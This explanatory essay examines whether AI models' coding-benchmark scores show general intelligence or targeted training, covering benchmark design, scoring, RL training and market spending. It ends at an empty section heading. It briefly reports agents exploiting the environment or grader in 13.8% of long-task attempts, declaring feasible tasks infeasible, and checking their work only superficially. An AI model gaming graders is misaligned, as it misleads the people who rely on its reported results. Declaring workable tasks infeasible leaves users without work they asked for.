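# Whether strength on coding benchmarks shows general intelligence or narrow training on code

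## What coding benchmarks test and how models are trained for them

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks, usually with automatic tests that check whether a model's code works. The strongest AI models now solve nearly all the tasks in some benchmarks, while the best models of 2023 failed almost every task of the same kind. The models may have become more capable in general, including at programming, or developers may have trained them so heavily on similar tasks that the scores are a poor guide to anything else.

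How coding scores are interpreted affects forecasts of AI progress. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) treated the ability to complete software engineering tasks unaided as a key component of the "Medium" level of risk from autonomous models. Forecasters who take coding scores as a sign of broad ability will expect AI to progress on a similar schedule in legal work, science and management, while those who credit targeted training will expect fast progress only where developers can build training tasks of the same quality.

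### One task, step by step

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark *SWE-bench* from GitHub, a site where programmers keep and discuss code. Users of a project file "issues" there to report bugs or request features. Developers respond with "pull requests", which are proposed changes to the code, often with new tests attached. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept only those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that included at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. This left 2,294 tasks.

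One of them concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The model receives the library's code at a commit (a saved version in the project's history) from before the developers fixed the bug. It also receives the issue, in which a user reports that calling the function `kernS` on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` crashed the program because it tried to read a variable, `kern`, that it had never set. The model has to find the function, work out why this input leaves the variable unset, and edit the code without seeing the tests.

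The grader then applies the edit and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in place; here, one checks that `kernS` turns the text into the expression 2*x/(x-1). Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix, and they catch edits that break something else. The model gets credit only if every test in both groups passes, so an edit that repairs `kernS` but makes a pass-to-pass test fail gets no credit.

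Much of the difficulty of SWE-bench lies in finding the code that needs to change. The average codebase has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, and the average human fix changes 33 lines. Jimenez and colleagues found that the models of the time often failed to locate the faulty code.

HumanEval, an older benchmark, consists of 164 programming problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They wrote new problems because the public code in their training data already contained solutions to many existing exercises. One problem gives the model the function name `incr_list`, a sentence explaining that the function should return a list with every element increased by 1, and two examples. A single line of Python solves it. An average of 7.7 tests per problem check the result, and there is no existing software for the model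 to search or damage.

Terminal-Bench tests more than writing code. The model works at a command line, typing commands and reading their output. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes version 2.0 as 89 tasks from fields such as system administration, security, scientific computing and machine learning. Each task has a written instruction, an isolated computing environment, a set of tests and a reference solution. The model may have to compile a program, train another model or repair a broken configuration, and it must complete the whole task.

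A high score on Terminal-Bench is somewhat better evidence of breadth than one on HumanEval, because its tasks require planning and knowledge of several fields. But in all three benchmarks the model receives a written request and a program checks the result, and much human work involves neither a written request nor an automated check.

### What a score counts

Most published scores are pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves with one attempt each. Chen and colleagues used the general form, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They drew n attempts at each problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged the following quantity over all problems:

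pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all failures. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n. A model that solves a problem in 2 of 10 attempts has a pass@1 of 0.2 and a pass@5 of 0.78.

Codex, the model Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem (pass@1) and 70.2% with a hundred. So a model may be able to solve a problem long before it can do so reliably, and training that only improves reliability can raise pass@1 a great deal.

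Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, prompts, memory and a control loop during a test. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, depending on the harness. The research organization Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that scores in its own tests rose significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded the harness, the environments and the limits on how much text a model may process.

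The gaps are smaller for recent models, but not trivial. On the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard run by Vals AI, a company that tests models, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent, a bare loop whose only tool is a command line, and 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 also did better in the bare loop (88.6%) than in Anthropic's own Claude Code (85.8%). These results seem to conflict with Nathan Lambert's claim in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that developers train frontier models inside their own harness, so testing them in a different one understates their ability. However, the runs in the companies' own products were several times shorter, so the models may have done less work on each task.

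Testing every model in a common harness makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't measure the quality of each company's own harness. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, pointed out this limitation in the official SWE-bench leaderboard, which gives every model the same prompt.

### How far scores have risen

In October 2023, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of SWE-bench. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts performance on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, at close to 100% of a human baseline in 2025, up from about 60% in 2024. The same report shows that the top model solved 76.8% of the tasks in February 2026, when models were tested under a common harness. By September 1, 2026, Vals AI listed a raw score of 97.0% for Claude Opus 5. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models.

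The scores of 1.96% and 97.0% are not directly comparable because the task sets differ. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 tasks from the original benchmark. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review the original tasks and discarded those with unclear issues or with tests that would reject a correct fix. Such faults were common. With the best open harness on each, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the selection. The selection also leans toward short tasks. The reviewers estimated that 455 of the 500 would take an experienced developer less than an hour.

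The test setup also limited Claude 2. It received the issue and the files a keyword search had found, wrote one patch, and could not run any code. When it was given the files that the human fix had changed instead, it solved 4.8% of the issues.

GPT-4o's score of 33.2% in August 2024, on the same 500 tasks and with a decent harness, is a fairer starting point. Going from a third of the tasks to nearly all of them in two years is still a very fast rise. The best score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also rose quickly, from 20% in February 2025 to 77.3% a year later, according to the AI Index.

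### How developers train the models

Training starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text and code from a very large corpus. Learning to predict code can by itself raise benchmark scores substantially. Chen and colleagues made Codex by training a GPT language model further on 159 GB of Python files from GitHub, which raised its HumanEval score from about zero to 28.8%. They expected starting with a language model to help, because the problems include English descriptions. To their surprise, the model learned faster than one trained from scratch but ended up no better. They suspected that this was because the code dataset was so large. Codex was small by present standards and HumanEval is a simple test, so the finding is limited evidence about larger models and harder tests, but it is an early case in which nearly all of a model's coding ability seems to have come from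 code data.

Post-training covers all training after pretraining that shapes a model for tasks, by imitation or by reward. For programming, much of it uses prompt-to-code data, which pairs a written request with either code that satisfies it or tests that check such code.

Pairs of requests and code can be used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. In an early case, Jimenez and colleagues gathered 19,000 issues and the matching human fixes from 37 Python projects, none of them among the 12 in the benchmark. They trained a model, SWE-Llama, to write the developers' patch when given the issue and the files the developers had changed. SWE-Llama solved 91 benchmark tasks when its input had the same form, close to Claude 2's 110. When a keyword search chose the files instead, the larger version of SWE-Llama solved only 0.70% of tasks, against 1.96%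 for Claude 2. Jimenez and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to edit every file in its input, which was correct in training but not when a search chose the files. The results show that imitation can teach a model habits specific to the training format along with the skill, but SWE-Llama was small and lightly trained, so they shouldn't be taken as evidence of how frontier models perform.

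SFT can also raise scores sharply. Pi and colleagues generated tasks in the Terminal-Bench format and recorded agents working through them. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the recordings, along with mathematics and coding problems adapted for the command line. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 3.4% to 27.4%.

Pairs of a request and its tests suit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Here the model has no solution to copy. It attempts a task, an automatic check runs, and training makes the behavior behind successful attempts more likely. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, describe such a training run at Surge AI, a company that builds training tasks. A typical task consists of a real code repository at a fixed commit, a request for a specific change, and hidden tests. The reward works like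 this:

- if any pass-to-pass test fails, the reward is 0;
- otherwise it is the share of the requested checks that pass.

An attempt that satisfies 3 of 12 checks without breaking any existing tests gets a reward of 0.25, but an attempt that breaks even one existing test gets zero, even if it satisfies all 12 checks. The model makes eight attempts at each task. The training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average of the eight and makes the model more likely to repeat what the better attempts did.

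Partial credit can let the model learn from a task even when all eight attempts fail, because some failed attempts may score higher than others. With an all-or-nothing reward, eight failures would earn identical rewards, and the model would learn nothing from them. A model that solves a task one time in ten would fail all eight attempts with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%.

Programming suits this method unusually well. A test suite runs in seconds or minutes, costs little, gives the same result every time and needs no human judge, and public repositories already contain many tests written by developers. Developing a legal strategy or a research plan is a hard-to-check task, meaning that no cheap automatic test can reliably judge the result. Parts of programming are also hard to check. Jimenez and colleagues warned that code that passes its tests can still be less thorough, efficient or readable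 than a person's.

Unfortunately, the same property makes programming attractive to benchmark builders. Jimenez and colleagues chose coding tasks partly because unit tests verify solutions easily. According to Lambert, popular benchmarks reflect the training goals of their time, and training and evaluation are starting to share the same environment code. The Surge AI tasks follow the formats of SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, but experts wrote each task from scratch, and Mehta and colleagues found no overlap with the benchmarks they used.

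That kind of training, called training on the test task, uses data that resembles a benchmark's tasks without containing its actual items. It is easy to confuse with contamination, which is the presence of a benchmark's own problems or answers in the training data. A developer can remove all contamination and still train extensively on the test task. How much the leading companies do so is hard to establish from outside. Pi and colleagues describe the data behind frontier command-line agents as largely undisclosed.

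### What "general intelligence" can mean

People who disagree about coding scores often mean different things by general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) sorts definitions of artificial general intelligence into families, including ones based on performance, psychometrics (the theory of mental testing) and skill acquisition.

On the performance view, a model is more generally intelligent the more kinds of work it does well, regardless of how it learned to do them. On this view, programming is one field among many, though a large and valuable one.

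In psychometrics, the general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many different tests. Researchers have found such a factor in the scores of AI models. The question here is whether models that code better than others also do better on tests unrelated to code, which a single model's coding score cannot show, however high it is.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks lie from that experience. Chollet writes that skill "is merely the output of the process of intelligence". If two models both solve 90% of a benchmark, one after a few hundred practice problems and the other after a million, they may differ enormously in intelligence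 by this definition, despite having the same score.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. Efficient learning is also hard to measure. Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks use puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorization, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that they may end up measuring skill at that class of puzzle. Scores can also depend on the harness. Lambert cites a puzzle environment in the third version, ARC-AGI-3, on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with a hand-crafted one. The higher score may partly reflect the skill of the people who built the harness.

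How we judge a model can depend on which of these meanings we use. For example, if a developer trained a model on millions of tasks in each of fifty professions and it did well in all of them, it would be highly general on the performance view but possibly quite unintelligent on Chollet's.

### Three parts of a coding score

A coding score can be split into three parts as a way to sort the evidence, although no test gives a separate score for each part.

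1. **Ability shared with non-code tasks.** In the SymPy example this includes reading the bug report with care, forming a guess about the cause, and checking the guess before acting on it. A mechanic or a doctor does much the same.
2. **Ability confined to code.** To repair `kernS`, a model must know when Python treats a variable as unset, and it must find its way around a large library. This is real skill and employers pay for it, but it is of no help in drafting a contract.
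3. **Familiarity with the particular benchmark.** This covers recognizing SymPy or even the actual fix, knowing what sort of patch the graders accept, and being used to the harness. It can raise the score without making the model any more useful on a new project.

The line between general and coding-specific skills is not sharp. Persistence over a long task might be a general trait, or it might appear only when a model works at a command line. The skills may also depend on one another, since skill in Python is of little use to a model that cannot follow the bug report.

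The dispute is about how much each part contributes to a score, since hardly anyone would claim that any of them contributes nothing. If most of the score comes from ability shared across fields, a rise in coding scores should come with gains in unrelated fields. If most of it comes from ability confined to code, the model will do well on unfamiliar software but less well in other fields. If most of it comes from familiarity with the tasks, the model will do poorly on newly written programming tasks.

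## The case that coding strength shows general ability

People who see coding scores as a sign of general ability claim that much of models' success on demanding software tasks comes from abilities that other fields also require, and that models will show the same abilities in other work.

Some companies have built their strategy on this claim. In *Poolside's journey to AGI*, Warner and Kant explain why their company, Poolside, began with coding models. They argue that building large software systems requires a model of the world, reasoning, planning and weighing alternatives, so mastering software "generalizes to being able to think and reason and plan". Reflection, another AI company, claimed more narrowly in *A Path to Superintelligence* (2025) that the advances needed for autonomous coding "extend naturally to broader categories of computer work".

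The argument runs like this:

1. Completing a long software task takes abilities that are not about code, such as planning and checking one's own work.
2. The best models can complete such tasks.
3. A model that has these abilities when it writes software also has them when it does other work.
4. Therefore the best models will also do well at other work that calls on these abilities.

Most of the disagreement is about whether the abilities used in coding carry over to other tasks. A person who plans software projects well can usually plan a house move too, but a model might have learned to plan only in the settings where its training rewarded planning.

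The companies' plans leave it unclear how much they expect coding ability to carry over to other work without further effort. Warner and Kant list extending their models' capabilities beyond software as a separate, later step. Reflection intends to use its coding system as a "blueprint" for other computer work. That could mean repeating the same kind of training in each field, which a company might do even if it expected no transfer at all.

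### What a long software task demands

The argument is easiest to follow with a task much longer than those in SWE-bench. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 20 projects that would take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours each. In one, the agent (a model together with its harness) has to rewrite a Ruby web application of about 4,000 lines in Rust, a stricter programming language. The instructions describe the result but not the method. A hidden grader then runs 22 checks based on about 2,000 recorded inputs and outputs.

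The work involves roughly these steps:

1. The agent reads the Ruby code to work out what the application does, including things nobody wrote down, such as how it responds to a badly formed request. This is reading an incomplete specification.
2. It decides how to divide up the new program and which parts to write first. Rust forces the programmer to settle many details that Ruby leaves open, so a poor early choice can mean a rewrite later. This is planning.
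3. It works through the parts while remembering what it has finished and what it decided earlier. The median attempt at a SWE-Marathon task takes 2,347 steps. This is keeping track of state.
4. It runs the new program, notices that a page comes out wrong, forms a guess about the cause and tests the guess. This is finding one's own errors.
5. It decides whether the job is done. It can't see the hidden checks, so it has to think of cases it has not yet tried. This is checking the result.

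The agent needs to know Ruby and Rust at every step, but that knowledge is never enough by itself. An accountant who moves a firm's books to a new system does much the same work. She has to discover unwritten conventions, choose an order of work, remember which accounts she has moved, trace discrepancies and confirm that the totals match.

The way agents fail supports this account. Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each task, and none succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts. Agents often failed because they checked their work poorly, declared the task infeasible or stopped too early, none of which shows a lack of programming language knowledge.

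However, the same results weaken the inference from ordinary coding scores to general ability. The test included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which both solve more than 80% of SWE-bench Verified in a bare harness. A model can therefore do very well on short tasks but plan and check its work too poorly for a long project. An argument from what software tasks demand should rest on results from long tasks, where scores were still low in June 2026. Newer models, which Desai and colleagues did not test, may do better. A pass is also evidence of planning and checking only if the agent did the work, and in 13.8% of attempts agents tried to exploit the environment or the grader instead.

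Software work may also demand less memory than other jobs. In a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, titled *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that AI had advanced quickly at coding because the codebase serves as an external memory, which few other jobs have. His video editors spend months learning his tastes and those of his audience, and much of what they learn is not written down.

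Amodei replied that a model can read a codebase and pick up what takes a new engineer six months to learn. He expects a future model to learn the editing job similarly, from past edits, audience comments and asking the staff questions. This is a good answer where the relevant knowledge is recorded or people can explain it. It is less convincing for jobs that depend on unrecorded knowledge people can't explain, and a coding score would overstate how well a model could do those jobs.

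### Generalization from broad training

Amodei's own case for general ability depends more on how companies train models than on the nature of programming. He told Patel that reinforcement learning is repeating the history of GPT-1 and GPT-2, two early OpenAI language models. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow body of literary text, which he recalls as fan fiction, and getting better at predicting that text did little to help the model predict other kinds. OpenAI then trained GPT-2 on a broad scrape of the web, and it began to generalize. Given a list of house sizes and prices, GPT-2 could continue the pattern, in effect doing a crude linear regression, although it had never seen that exact problem.

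Amodei says that reinforcement learning started narrow, with math contests, then expanded to code, and that companies are now applying it to many other tasks. He expects models to generalize more as the range of tasks widens.

This claim is about breadth of training and gives code no special role. If the analogy holds, a model whose reinforcement learning consisted only of coding tasks would resemble GPT-1, doing well on its own material and poorly elsewhere. A high coding score would then be weak evidence of general ability unless we also knew that the model had trained on many other things. Frontier models might well have broad ability, but their coding strength would be one effect of broad training, not the source of their other abilities.

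The analogy is also incomplete, because broad data can teach a model things it can apply to new tasks but also leaves fewer tasks that are new. A web scrape contains recipes, court rulings and chess commentary, so GPT-2 may have improved on varied text partly because it had seen more kinds of text. The regression example suggests that GPT-2 could do something unfamiliar, but it is an anecdote about a simple pattern.

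Patel asked why companies pay for environments that train models to use particular programs, such as Excel or Slack, if models generalize. Amodei answered that developers collect many tasks so that the model will generalize beyond them, not to cover every skill, just as nobody expects pre-training to cover every possible sentence. This answer is coherent, but a company that saw no transfer would buy the same environments to cover the skills one by one, so the purchases are not evidence for either view. Testing whether models generalize requires tasks that developers left out of the training.

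Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, made a more detailed case in August 2026 in Patel's interview *Ryan Greenblatt*. He suspects that companies train models on tasks very different from the work people later give them, so a good deal of transfer must already be happening. The models do not strike him as narrow savants, and he finds it hard to name a field, even one where results are difficult to verify, in which they have not improved a great deal since GPT-4.

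Greenblatt expects training on varied environments to teach models a general skill of getting up to speed. A model could then learn on the job to be an engineer at the chipmaker TSMC, without having trained for it. He sees the beginnings of this skill in how models handle large codebases. He estimates that a current model can understand one in an hour about as well as a person does after a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years.

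If Greenblatt is right about the mismatch between training and use, that mismatch is strong evidence of transfer. But he is guessing about private training data. The models' improvement in every field could also be explained by companies training them in every field, and Patel gives much of the credit to data that companies bought from human experts in each discipline.

### Code as a means to other work

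Even if planning and checking did not carry over, programming skill could make a model useful in many fields, because programs can do so much of the work. Anthropic's *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK* (2025) describes how the company's staff came to use Claude Code, its programming tool, for research, video creation and note-taking. Anthropic built the tool to give a model the command line and file access that programmers have, which also let the model analyze data, search the web and draw charts. When a user asks Claude for a spreadsheet or slide deck, the model writes a Python script that produces the file.

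Anthropic's main example is an email assistant. If the user wants a figure from a PDF sent months ago, the assistant can search the mailbox, write a program that downloads the attachment and converts it to text, and search the text for the figure. Anthropic describes this as the same loop the model follows when it programs: gather context, act, verify, repeat. The verification step is weaker outside code, though. A simple rule can check that an email address is valid, but to check the tone of a draft, Anthropic suggests asking a second language model, a method it warns is generally not very robust.

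OpenAI made a similar claim for one of its coding models in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026). It describes its Codex product as moving beyond writing code to "using it as a tool to operate a computer". The announcement includes these comparisons with GPT-5.2, the company's general model at the time:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering in four languages | 55.6% | 56.8% |
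| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line tasks | 62.2% | 77.3% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Productivity tasks on a visual desktop | 37.9% | 64.7% |
| GDPval (wins or ties) | Knowledge work from 44 occupations | 70.9% | 70.9% |

The rise of almost 27 points on desktop tasks is what we would expect if skill at the command line helped a model operate other software. But OpenAI may have trained the model on desktop tasks directly, in which case the gain would not be transfer. The flat result on GDPval counts against the general-ability view, especially since GPT-5.3-Codex ran at a higher reasoning setting than GPT-5.2. Still, this is one comparison between two models, and the SWE-Bench Pro score barely changed either.

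People outside software have taken up these tools. According to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), knowledge workers make up about 20% of Codex's more than 5 million weekly users, and their number is growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. They mostly use it to create documents such as reports and spreadsheets. OpenAI also reports that the number of individual users who are not developers grew 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026, presumably from a small base.

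One objection is that a tool can be useful without general understanding. Spreadsheet software is useful in nearly every office, but it doesn't understand accounting. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) gives an example involving Codex. A researcher named Hall had it update an old research paper, and with little prompting it gathered new data, ran the analyses, made the figures and drafted a new paper. Hall then hired a graduate student to audit the work by hand. The audit showed that Codex had failed to collect all the data it needed and had misclassified some of what it did collect. Hall concluded that Codex needed close supervision by someone with PhD-level expertise. The mistakes look more like failures of research judgment than of programming.

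Someone who holds the performance view of intelligence can reply that the only problem with Hall's paper is that Codex did not yet do the work well enough.

Another reply is that a model can't write the right program for a job without understanding the job. To write a script that calculates a company's tax, for example, it has to know how to treat each expense as well as how to write Python. This is a good point, but the model learned about tax in pre-training or from tasks about tax, rather than from learning to code. Its coding skill lets it use that knowledge.

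### What the position predicts

If coding strength reflects general ability, training that makes a model better at code should also raise its scores on tasks that involve no code and that it was not trained on. A model that became better at repairing software should also become better at finding contradictions in a contract or planning an event on a fixed budget. Gains in mathematics are harder to interpret, because companies also train models on mathematics directly. Puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI are a better test, provided that developers have not trained models on similar ones.

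If coding strength shows general ability, models should also rank in a similar order on coding and on other tasks. This is a weaker test, because a company with more computing power and better staff could train separately for every field and lead in all of them without any transfer between fields. A close match between the rankings would therefore only mildly support the general-ability view, though a poor match would count heavily against it.

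The reasons for holding the view lead to different expectations about particular experiments:

- If long software tasks build up planning and checking in a form that works anywhere, training on code alone should help in other fields.
- If Amodei is right that generalization comes from breadth, training on code alone should help little. Adding more kinds of tasks should raise scores on the kinds that developers left out.
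- If code matters mainly as a tool, the gains should appear when a model can write and run programs, and they should shrink when it has to answer without them.

The view that coding strength shows general ability does not require equal gains in every field. Greenblatt told Patel that he expects models to remain far better in some fields than in others, so smaller gains outside code would not refute him. The view would be much harder to defend if coding scores kept climbing for several generations of models while scores on unfamiliar non-code tasks stayed flat.

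## The case that coding strength comes from targeted training

People who credit targeted training disagree about what it produces. Some say developers have trained models on tasks so similar to the benchmarks that the scores overstate how well the models program, let alone how well they do anything else. Others say the models really are good at programming and much else, but that developers had to work on each ability separately because none emerged from work on another.

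### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence and used to work at OpenAI, argued that coding strength comes from targeted training in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He wanted to explain why models did very well on hard evaluations while their economic impact lagged far behind and they made strange mistakes. For example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the user points that out, the model brings back the first bug, and it can keep alternating between the two.

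Sutskever's explanation begins with how developers choose training data. In pre-training they use all the text they can get, but in reinforcement learning (RL) they have to decide which environments to build. An RL environment is a setting, such as a code repository or a copy of Excel, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts. Sutskever has heard that every company has a team producing them. He suspects that these teams, perhaps without meaning to, take their ideas from the evaluations because they want good scores on release day. If models also generalize poorly, they will do much better on the evaluations than in real work.

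Developers can easily turn an evaluation into training material because both consist of a prompt, an environment and a grader, as Niederman, Yang and Erdil explain in *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*. The three work at Mechanize, which sells RL environments. According to Erdil, developers could often make early software engineering environments from public repositories and their existing tests. Jimenez and colleagues made SWE-bench the same way. Barber and Denain mention in Epoch AI's newsletter that the company Prime Intellect has offered bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks. So some people build training tasks from benchmarks, although this doesn't show that the leading companies do.

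Sutskever illustrated his view with two students. One practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves all the problems, memorizes the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the student who practiced less would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem in existence and generate more.

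A high score can stop being a sign of talent after enough practice. In the analogy, only a fast learner could reach a high level after 100 hours, but many people might reach it after 10,000.

However, a model trained heavily on coding problems may still have wider ability. A gifted student might also practice for 10,000 hours, and her contest results wouldn't distinguish her from a slow learner who had practiced as long. Developers have reason to train every model this way because high scores help sell it. Heavy training therefore makes a high score poor evidence of wider ability, but showing that a model lacks that ability takes other evidence.

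Sutskever's other evidence is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he considers obvious. He argues that people may learn to see and move easily because evolution prepared them for it, but that evolution can't have prepared them for programming, which they still learn quickly and reliably. He infers that people may have a better way of learning. This is plausible, but it mostly concerns how much practice a learner needs, while the dispute about coding scores is over how widely a learner can use a skill after acquiring it. For example, a model might need a million problems to learn to check its work, but then be able to do so in every field.

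The analogy also leaves out pre-training. When Patel asked what the quicker student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever answered that the student had the "it" factor, which doesn't explain the talent. Patel suggested that pre-training might amount to 10,000 free hours of practice in many fields. Sutskever said that more pre-training makes a model better at everything, "more or less uniformly". A drilled student who resembled a model would therefore also have read much of the internet before starting to practice, and part of the contest score would reflect that reading.

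The analogy fits programming contests better than tests such as SWE-bench. Contest problems are short puzzles that have little in common with most programming jobs. Someone who spent 10,000 hours (about five years of full-time work) fixing bugs in real projects would be an experienced programmer. Training on tasks like those in SWE-bench could therefore teach a model a lot of useful programming but nothing about contracts.

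Ashvin Nair agrees with Sutskever about generalization. He worked on OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 and now leads model development at Cursor, which makes a programming tool. According to the notes to his interview, *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*, he thinks reinforcement learning doesn't generalize beyond the training distribution, the range of tasks the model trained on. The notes also mention his surprise at how little changed in the world after OpenAI reached gold-medal level at an international programming olympiad. His view contradicts Greenblatt's guess that a good deal of transfer is already happening, and Nair was better placed to know, at least about the models he worked on.

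A Mechanize test shows what a gap between trained routine and judgment might look like. Niederman and colleagues describe giving models 24 hours to write an emulator, a program that imitates a console, for Nintendo's old Game Boy Advance. The models could compare their work with a perfect emulator on any game and any sequence of button presses, but most only checked that games started. The more sophisticated ones, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, sometimes pressed a button to get past the start menu, but none played on. Their emulators typically started games well but performed very poorly once play began.

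The models followed the routine of writing tests and making them pass, but they didn't account for what a player would do. We would expect this from drilling on tasks with clear requirements. But the task may also just be very hard, and Mechanize has a commercial interest in showing that models need better training data.

### Deep and contingent worlds

The domain-by-domain view doesn't depend on models being worse programmers than their scores suggest. Greg Burnham sets it out in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, where he asks why models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once. He describes two possible worlds:

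- In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. All a developer can do is raise that ability, and the model then improves at everything.
- In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and a developer has to do unrelated work to improve each one. Models improve across the board because customers want many abilities and developers put in the work.

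AI systems have excelled at particular tasks through both narrow and broad training. AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialized systems at many language tasks.

Benchmark scores look about the same whether models do well at both coding and other tasks because developers train them on both or because the tasks draw on a shared underlying ability. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* discusses a similar pattern in people, whose arm strength and leg strength tend to go together. One reason is that athletes train their whole bodies, much as developers train models on many tasks. Another is that arm and leg muscles are alike and belong to the same body, which is closer to the shared-ability explanation. Measuring how much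 people can lift won't show which reason matters more.

Burnham sees a little evidence for the contingent world in Anthropic's models, which were excellent at agentic coding but not exceptional at advanced math. In that world, progress depends on how far developers can get by putting "an insane number of things in distribution", a question he takes from the writer Steve Newman. A task is in distribution if it resembles something the model trained on.

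Burnham doubts that there is any limit in principle to how far developers can raise each benchmark score, as long as they can get the right data and enough computing power. But they would get little help from generalization, so every percentage point on every benchmark would take more data and computing power.

### The market for training tasks

Developers pay for a great deal of training material. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at startups that build training environments, and found that a single task usually costs $200 to $2,000. In rare cases, an especially complex software engineering task can cost $20,000. A copy of a website for models to practice on costs about $20,000, and one interviewee said a good copy of Slack costs around $300,000. Buyers pay four to five times as much for exclusive use.

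Some coding tasks come from private code. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that data vendors spend heavily on companies' GitHub repositories, which record bugs and the engineers' fixes. Developers can turn these records into tasks like those in SWE-bench. For a task such as making slides, a vendor might build a copy of PowerPoint and hire consultants and designers to write the grading criteria.

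Estimates of total spending vary widely:

- Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year.
- ForkLog, a news site, reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and RL environments in 2025, rising to $8 billion by 2030.
- Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's spending with vendors of coding and computer-use environments at only tens of millions of dollars a year.

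Some of these figures are plans and others are estimates. They cover different things, and none covers coding tasks alone. Even the largest are well below what companies spend on computing. Barber and Denain, for example, cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

The market also extends far beyond code. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data in many professions, was billing at a rate of $2 billion a year in July 2026, with 60–70% of that going to contractors, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. In November its chief executive announced $750 million in new funding. Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that "every job in the economy will need its own agents." This is close to the domain-by-domain view, but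 his company profits if customers believe it.

These prices give a rough answer to Newman's question. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion buys 500,000 to 5 million tasks. If a field took 10,000 tasks, a number chosen only for illustration, the money would cover 50 to 500 fields, not counting computing costs. A large company could plausibly buy training for most common kinds of office work. Covering practices that differ between workplaces, such as how a particular firm handles disputed invoices, would be much harder.

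However, heavy spending on training data doesn't show that transfer is weak. Burnham points out that companies might buy this much data even if reinforcement learning generalizes very well across tasks. Strong transfer would make each task more valuable, because training on it would also help in other fields, so companies might buy more tasks.

What companies buy is better evidence than how much they spend, but it supports both sides. Barber and Denain found rapid growth in training environments for office tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, which suggests that training on code hadn't made models good enough at such work. But one founder told them that math tasks are easy to create and "don't transfer as well to other capabilities", and a researcher wanted tasks that draw on common skills. Transfer wouldn't matter to buyers if models improved only at the tasks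 they were trained on, so these remarks suggest that at least some transfer occurs.

Patel takes the purchases as a sign that models are not close to learning as people do. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argues that if models will soon learn on the job, there is no point in training them beforehand in skills such as using Excel. This is too strong, because a company might expect models to learn on the job in three years and still want to sell one that can use Excel now.

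### Hanson on the dimensions of intelligence

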